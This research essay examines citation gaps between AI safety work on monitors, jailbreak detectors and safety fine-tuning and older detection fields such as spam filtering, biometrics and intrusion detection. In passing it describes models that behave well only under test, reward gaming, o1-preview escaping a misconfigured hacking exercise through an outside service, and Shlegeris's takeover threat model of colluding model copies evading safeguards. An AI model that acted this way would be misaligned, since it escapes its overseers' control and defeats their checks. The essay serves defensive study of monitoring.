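*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) applies lessons from cybersecurity to language models. Fine-tuning is extra training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests. The paper describes the long contest over image classifiers, in which about 9,000 papers produced no lasting defence. It cites Szegedy and Goodfellow for the origins of that contest, and its reference list contains neither the spam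 papers of 2004 and 2005 nor any work by Biggio. Judging by these citations, the history that reached these AI safety researchers seems to start in 2014.

Their six comparisons are:

| Issue in AI safety | Counterpart in cybersecurity | Proposed lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Users' text can override a developer's instructions | Attackers' data can overwrite parts of a running program | Separate instructions from data |
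| People keep finding new jailbreaks | People keep finding unknown software flaws | Make attacks cost more than defences |
| Developers add safety after the main training | Engineers added security to internet routing afterwards | Design for safety from the start |
| Models earn rewards by tricks | Network operators can announce false routes | Verify results independently |
| A model may behave well only in tests | Malicious programs look for signs of a test machine | Do not infer safety from tests alone |
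| Failure could be catastrophic | Spacecraft software must not fail | Use mathematical proof |

The clearest testable claim comes from the comparison with malicious programs that recognise a test. Such programs look for signs of an artificial environment, such as an unusually small hard drive, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Researchers could give an AI agent the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and add a third version with irrelevant differences as a control. If the agent misbehaved in 2% of runs with the signs and 6% without them, about 370 independent runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The paper has no such evidence. Its main example is OpenAI's o1-preview, which got around a broken hacking exercise by using a service outside the intended environment. This shows that the model exploited a badly configured test, but doesn't show that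 it behaved better because it recognised one.

Separating instructions from data can also be tested. A team could train two models that differ only in whether the developer's instructions arrive through a channel that users can't write to, then count how often each model obeys instructions planted in a document. The nine defences of 2018 illustrate why the attackers should know about the channel and adapt to it. Williams-King and colleagues note that OpenAI has tried training models to give some instructions priority, and that jailbreaks still exploit the confusion between instructions and data. Such training doesn't create a strict boundary, so its limited success doesn't refute the idea.

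Researchers could test the claim about late additions by giving two models the same safety examples, one throughout its main training and the other only afterwards. They would then measure how often each model complies with harmful requests in languages or formats missing from those examples. They should also check whether the answers are usable, because in one of the paper's demonstrations the model complied but produced near-nonsense.

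Williams-King and colleagues predict that jailbreak attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences. This is too vague to test, since anyone could call a defence "principled" after it succeeds. A better version would name the defences in advance and predict how many hours skilled people need to defeat each one. The phishing contest is a reason to measure hours as well as queries.

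The other two comparisons are less useful. A network operator that announces a false route is pursuing its own interests, whereas a model that games its reward is responding to a faulty measure of success. Independent verification may well help in both cases, but people can test that for AI systems without knowing anything about internet routing. The comparison with spacecraft leads to a recommendation, not a prediction. To keep errors very rare in a program of 400,000 lines, NASA reportedly spends about $30 million a year, or $75 a line, and missions still fail. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty for AI: the properties people most want to prove involve human intentions, which nobody knows how to state precisely enough for a proof.

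## Why the gaps arise and whether they matter

Nobody has established why deep-learning researchers repeated parts of the research on spam, or why papers on AI monitors seem to cite so little of the older work on detection. Several explanations are plausible, and each could be tested because it implies something about who cites what.

### Six explanations

AI safety is a young field, and Juric and colleagues found that its output has risen sharply since 2015. Authors in fast-growing fields mostly cite recent papers. Nguyen and Eger put the average age of references in AI subfields below seven years in 2022, while Wahle and colleagues note that mathematicians and physicists have not turned towards recent work in this way. If this preference for recent papers were the whole explanation, AI safety papers would still cite recent work from the older fields, but the six reference lists on AI monitoring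 contain no clear case of that.

Differences in vocabulary could also keep researchers from finding relevant work in other fields. Biometrics researchers call the share of missed attacks APCER, speech researchers call it *P*miss, and machine learning researchers call it the false-negative rate. A search for one term will miss papers that use the others. Even within AI research, the safety and ethics communities disagree about what "alignment" means, according to Roytburg and Miller. But shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that knowledge will spread. The spam papers *Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning* appeared about ten years before deep-learning researchers began to study "adversarial examples", and the deep-learning researchers still repeated some of the work. AI search tools can now find papers by meaning as well as by wording. If authors who use these tools cite the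 older fields no more often than other authors do, vocabulary is not the main obstacle.

Much alignment research appears on forums and as preprints, which the usual citation databases cover badly. Poor coverage can make a gap look wider than it is, because a forum post may discuss an older field at length without adding a citation to any database. It also makes specialists in fraud or speech less likely to come across AI safety work and offer help. But it doesn't explain why AI safety researchers would overlook papers that are in every index. Counting the links in a random sample of forum posts would test whether poor coverage inflates the gaps. If the posts link to the older fields as rarely as the papers cite them, poor coverage explains little of the gaps.

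Price may be an obstacle too. ISO sells the biometric testing standard, and few people will buy a document they don't know they need. Access also affects how accurately authors report a result. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) used software to compare about 13 million pairs of sentences, each pairing a published claim with a later paper's report of it. The reports were more faithful when the original paper was free to read, recent, or from the same field. But the six papers on AI monitoring cite neither Axelsson's 1999 paper nor the toolkit paper by Brümmer and de Villiers, though both are free online. The paywall explanation would be stronger if AI researchers regularly cited a field's free papers and overlooked only its paid standards.

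Banks keep their fraud detection methods secret, and AI developers have similar reasons to hide how their monitors work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026) quotes researchers who were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model theft. Companies may have such defences but no reason to publish them. A developer's staff may also already use methods from fraud analytics without telling anyone. Secrecy should matter least in fields such as speech technology, where researchers have tested their systems in public for decades. But the six papers cite speech research no more than fraud research, so secrecy cannot be the general explanation.

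Finally, researchers may neglect old results because conferences and journals reward new ones. A team that borrows a threshold rule from speech research may get a better monitor but has no new method to announce. Zhang's study of incentives concerns a related imbalance, between research on attacks and on defences. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 literature reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24. Zhang could calculate the ratio for 15 of another 21 reviews, and it averaged 2.15.

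The size of the imbalance depends heavily on the choice of reviews. If we count a paper once for each review that cites it, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified defences instead raises the ratio to 1.92.

Zhang argues that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, whereas a defence has to withstand attackers who adapt to it. Monitors are defences, so this could discourage work on them, but it wouldn't by itself stop authors from borrowing old ideas. Attack papers also outnumber defence papers by much less in AI venues (1.12 to 1) than in security venues (2.10 to 1). A more direct test of whether rewards for novelty discourage borrowing would compare acceptance rates for papers that import an established method and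 papers of similar quality that propose a new one. If the rates are equal, rewards for novelty are not the obstacle.

Short memory and rewards for novelty seem the most plausible of these explanations, because they would affect all five older fields. The evidence for both is indirect.

### Could the gaps be harmless?

AI researchers may cite little from the older fields because they need little from them. Much of the useful knowledge is general and can be stated briefly. Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can work out how a low base rate reduces precision, or correct the scores of a model trained on subsampled data. Much of the rest concerns fake fingerprints, telephone handsets and stolen cards, and does not apply to language models.

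Developers of AI monitors also have advantages that banks and border agencies lack. They can read a model's activations, rerun the same situation hundreds of times, generate labelled examples of misbehaviour on demand and retrain the system they are monitoring. Some old problems, such as reviewer fatigue, matter less when AI models review the alarms.

Knowing an older field doesn't guarantee good practice. Arp and colleagues found at least three common mistakes in each of 30 security papers, and biometrics researchers often report the averages that their own standard warns against. Borrowed methods can do harm, as Zhou and Wang found with the adjustment from speaker verification. Reading old papers also takes time that researchers could spend testing current models.

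These points are convincing about the design of detectors but weaker about testing, because a team that doesn't know its test is misleading has no reason to look for a better one. The jailbreak detector MTK had good reported average results, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that on one language model it missed almost every prompt from one attack family. Anyone who followed the biometric standard would have looked for such a weakness from the start.

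But Tehabsim and colleagues found it in the same year without citing any biometrics research, so the gap delayed the finding by at most a few months. Delays may be longer elsewhere. In adversarial machine learning, researchers kept using weak tests of defences for about five years, longer than most AI models stay in use.

The gaps would be hard to dismiss as harmless if a standard test from an older field exposed a serious failure in a monitor that a developer relied on, and the developer's own tests had missed it. Tehabsim and colleagues come close to such a result, but they tested research detectors on old language models.

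### The fields that Shlegeris draws on

Some AI safety researchers do look for help in other fields. In *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compares several fields he draws on when thinking about how to stop AI systems from seizing power from people. He mainly wants safeguards that would work even if the models tried to get around them. He bases his judgements on reading and experience, not experiments.

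| Field | Value for preventing AI takeover | How its practitioners judge whether safeguards suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threats | The closest analogy | Checklists, common sense and some mock attacks |
| Computer security | Directly relevant, but calls for a different way of thinking | No unified method apart from mock attacks |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Probably the closest in method | Game-theoretic models of costs and risks |
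| Safety engineering | Less than many AI safety researchers think | Structured arguments, the most methodical approach |
| Physical security | Probably small | Checklists and mock attacks |
| History of war, coups and politics | Broad lessons only | Not discussed |

An employee who abuses access to a company's computers resembles a misbehaving AI model, because in both cases the company granted the access and needs the work. But Shlegeris points out that copies of a model may all misbehave together, since they could all have the same hidden aim. By contrast, it is very unlikely that 90% of a large technology company's employees are spies. A company can ask one employee to check another's work because they probably aren't conspiring, but it can't assume the same of two copies of a model.

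Other differences favour the developer, who has far more power over a model than over an employee. The developer can observe everything the model does and quickly train it to follow new procedures, and the model can't talk to colleagues outside work. But developers know less about a model's possible motives than employers know about people's.

Computer security and safety engineering mainly deal with systems whose parts people understand, and which fail when those parts interact in unexpected ways. AI models have fewer designed parts, and people understand them much less well. Safety engineers also seldom face an adversary, unlike adversarial risk analysts, who have used game theory to schedule airport security and coast guard patrols. Shlegeris thinks the case for these analysts' algorithms is somewhat weaker for AI, because developers know less about what their adversary can do, and doesn't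 know of anyone who has used such an analysis to argue that they had met their safety obligations.

The essay leaves out biometrics, speech technology, intrusion detection and nuclear inspection, and it covers fraud only through a charity's account of being defrauded. These fields may have little to offer, but the omissions may also arise because Shlegeris asks which safeguards to combine and whether the combination is enough, while most of the older research on detection is about how well a single detector works.

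Two of the omitted fields have part of what Shlegeris finds missing elsewhere. A biometric tester can report the most successful attack of a given difficulty, and a nuclear inspector can state the chance of detecting the loss of a chosen quantity of nuclear material. Neither result covers attacks or hidden stockpiles that nobody thought of, so each would be only part of an argument that safeguards are sufficient. The omission of inspection research is only partial, because adversarial risk analysis uses much the same game theory.

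### Knowledge that travels without citations

The essay was published on a blog, so a study of conference papers would miss its discussion of six fields. Even in formal papers, reference lists can greatly understate how far an idea has spread.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often physics papers mention a discovery without citing its source. They used software to find phrases that point unmistakably to one discovery, and counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used such a phrase without citing the work that introduced it. Across 343 topics, the original papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The more often authors discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. For most of the topics examined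 in detail, about 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited another paper that did cite the original.

This supports the objection that missing citations don't prove missing knowledge. But Meng and colleagues counted only papers that name the discovery, and most of their evidence concerns physicists writing about physics. Their results don't show that an idea has reached another field when papers there never mention it. Someone could similarly search papers about AI monitors for phrases such as "detection cost function" or "presentation attack". "Base-rate fallacy" would be less informative because it isn't specific to intrusion detection.

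One piece of advice has clearly reached AI monitoring by an indirect route. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues studied attacks that try to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Most researchers judged these attacks by their average accuracy or AUROC. Carlini and colleagues gave an example of why this misleads:

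- Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else.
- Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone.

Both attacks have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. A real attack with about 60% accuracy detected none of the training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1% or less. They noted that this was already typical in computer security and cited work on phishing, malware, network intrusion and spam.

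Tehabsim and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues for this advice when they discuss jailbreak detectors. They also cite Axelsson, and Sommer and Paxson, on the harm false alarms cause. So the idea reached them directly from intrusion detection and also through privacy research. They work in a cybersecurity department, so they might have known it without either source. A single paper shows that the route exists, but not how many researchers have learned the advice that way.

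Other researchers now follow the advice too, whatever their source for it. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified statements by AI agents that has an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detects 56.8% of the bad cases when set to flag at most 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit is 1%. The AUROC alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

### Caveats that get lost

Results often lose detail as they spread, even when authors cite their sources. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a letter about opioid use among hospital patients. By 2017, more than 600 papers had cited it, and Chen and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of these mentioned the hospital setting. Later authors used the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general, which contributed to the epidemic of addiction.

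Chen and colleagues also found a "telephone effect". If one paper reports a claim inaccurately, later papers that cite both it and the original tend to be less accurate too. The study scored accuracy by how closely two sentences match, so a low score can mean only that an author reported a narrower point. The effect is still a reason to expect advice to lose accuracy as it passes from intrusion detection through privacy research to AI monitoring. If a paper doesn't cite its source, readers can't easily check the original for missing caveats.

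In this case, a low detection rate means something different in AI monitoring than in privacy research. An attack that exposes 1% of patients with certainty is a serious breach of privacy, but a monitor that catches 1% of sabotage is almost useless. Privacy researchers can therefore insist on a very low false-alarm rate, while AI developers also have to weigh the cases they would miss. The 0.1% false-alarm limit isn't a ready-made standard for monitors. Alfano and colleagues use a limit of 5% on difficult harmless traces, and Tehabsim and colleagues emphasise 1%. A suitable limit depends on what happens after an alarm and how common bad cases are.

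Carlini and colleagues deliberately left out the base rate, because nobody usually knows what share of records was in the training data. Anyone who runs a monitor has to include it. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60% of the alarms from its best monitor of AI agents would be correct "at realistic base rates". But it uses a base rate of 8.1%, the share of bad cases in the test set. The monitor catches 95.4% of bad cases and flags 5.6% of harmless ones. If 0.8% of runs were bad, as in Gray Swan's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, only 12% of the alarms would be correct. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be.

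People can also lose track of what the false-alarm rate counts. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which appears in three of the six reference lists. That paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each response and setting a threshold that 1% of harmless responses would exceed. The released code instead pools the individual tokens (words or parts of words) from all the responses and sets a threshold that 1% of the tokens exceed. The replication matched the published performance only when it copied the code. Averages vary less than single scores, so the two thresholds can differ considerably, although a table could report either as "1% false alarms".

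Privacy researchers have since published further caveats that a reader of only the 2021 paper would miss. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that attacks with a low overall false-alarm rate can have rates up to several thousand times higher in some subgroups. Speech researchers saw a smaller version of this among groups of speakers in the 1990s, and it may also happen among groups of people who use an AI system.

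*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) adds that nobody can estimate a false-alarm rate without knowing how the harmless cases arose. Outsiders don't know how a company sampled its training data, so they can't tell how often an attack would wrongly indicate that the company trained on someone's data. AI developers are better placed because they can sample their own traffic. An outside evaluator without access to that traffic would have the same difficulty as the privacy researchers.

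### Proposals for closing the gaps

Some people want to search older literature systematically, as Swanson's successors did for medicine with modest results. In another essay for the OECD, Malliaraki and Berditchevskaia describe Solvent, a project in which people mark the problems and findings in papers so that software can learn to find analogies between them. Searching for analogies suits AI monitoring better than Swanson's method does, because fraud detection and biometrics methods solve analogous problems. But they also describe an experiment in which a recommendation algorithm meant to produce lucky discoveries confused groups instead of helping them. A language model could now read thousands of old papers on detection and suggest uses for each one. The hard part would be rejecting the bad suggestions. Researchers could test how well the model does this by including decoy results that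 have no bearing on monitors.

Researchers from two fields could also write reviews together. Malliaraki and Berditchevskaia warn that literature reviews may overlook relevant work from other disciplines, and joint authorship should make that less likely. In adversarial machine learning, *Wild Patterns* reviewed the spam papers and the deep-learning papers together, but nobody has measured whether it changed how researchers tested their defences.

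The evidence for hiring across fields is also thin. Shlegeris calls adversarial risk analysis "kind of obscure" and thanks Charlie Griffin for pointing it out, so at least one field reached AI safety through a personal contact. Tehabsim and colleagues are cybersecurity researchers and cite work on intrusion detection, but MTK also comes from cybersecurity researchers, and its 102 references include no clear example of such work. Hiring someone from an older field may therefore help only if that person's job is to bring the field's methods into AI safety.

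Malliaraki and Berditchevskaia suggest that research councils and universities create careers for people who combine existing knowledge, as well as doctoral programmes that cross disciplines. This would directly address the rewards for novelty, but they give no evidence that such posts lead to better research. Zhang also wants better incentives for defensive work but doesn't specify which changes would produce them.

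A randomised trial could provide some evidence at low cost. Half of the teams in a competition to build monitors would get a short guide to results from the older fields, and the other half would get an equally long guide to recent machine learning. The organisers would then test all the monitors on attack families that no team had seen. With about 26 teams in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations).

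AI safety may gain more from adopting another field's practices than from using its results. Speech researchers, for example, have long had outsiders test their systems on data whose answers the researchers don't know. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks.

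Navaie calls this a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers. One person classified all ten papers, and the 95% interval for the share citing independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. The data would therefore still fit a practice found in a quarter of papers, although Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. The measure also misses most replications, because other teams usually attempt these after a paper appears. *Did you lie?*, for instance, independently checks the deception probe, but the original paper on the probe could not have cited that check. Counting later papers that repeat a result would be a fairer test. The pilot also doesn't show whether alignment researchers cite older fields, since a team could verify a claim without reading anything about fraud or biometrics.

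Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, one of which would require at least one independent, hostile replication of every major safety claim. In a trial on eight papers, raters applied the code consistently, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Nobody has yet tested whether following the code makes monitors more reliable.
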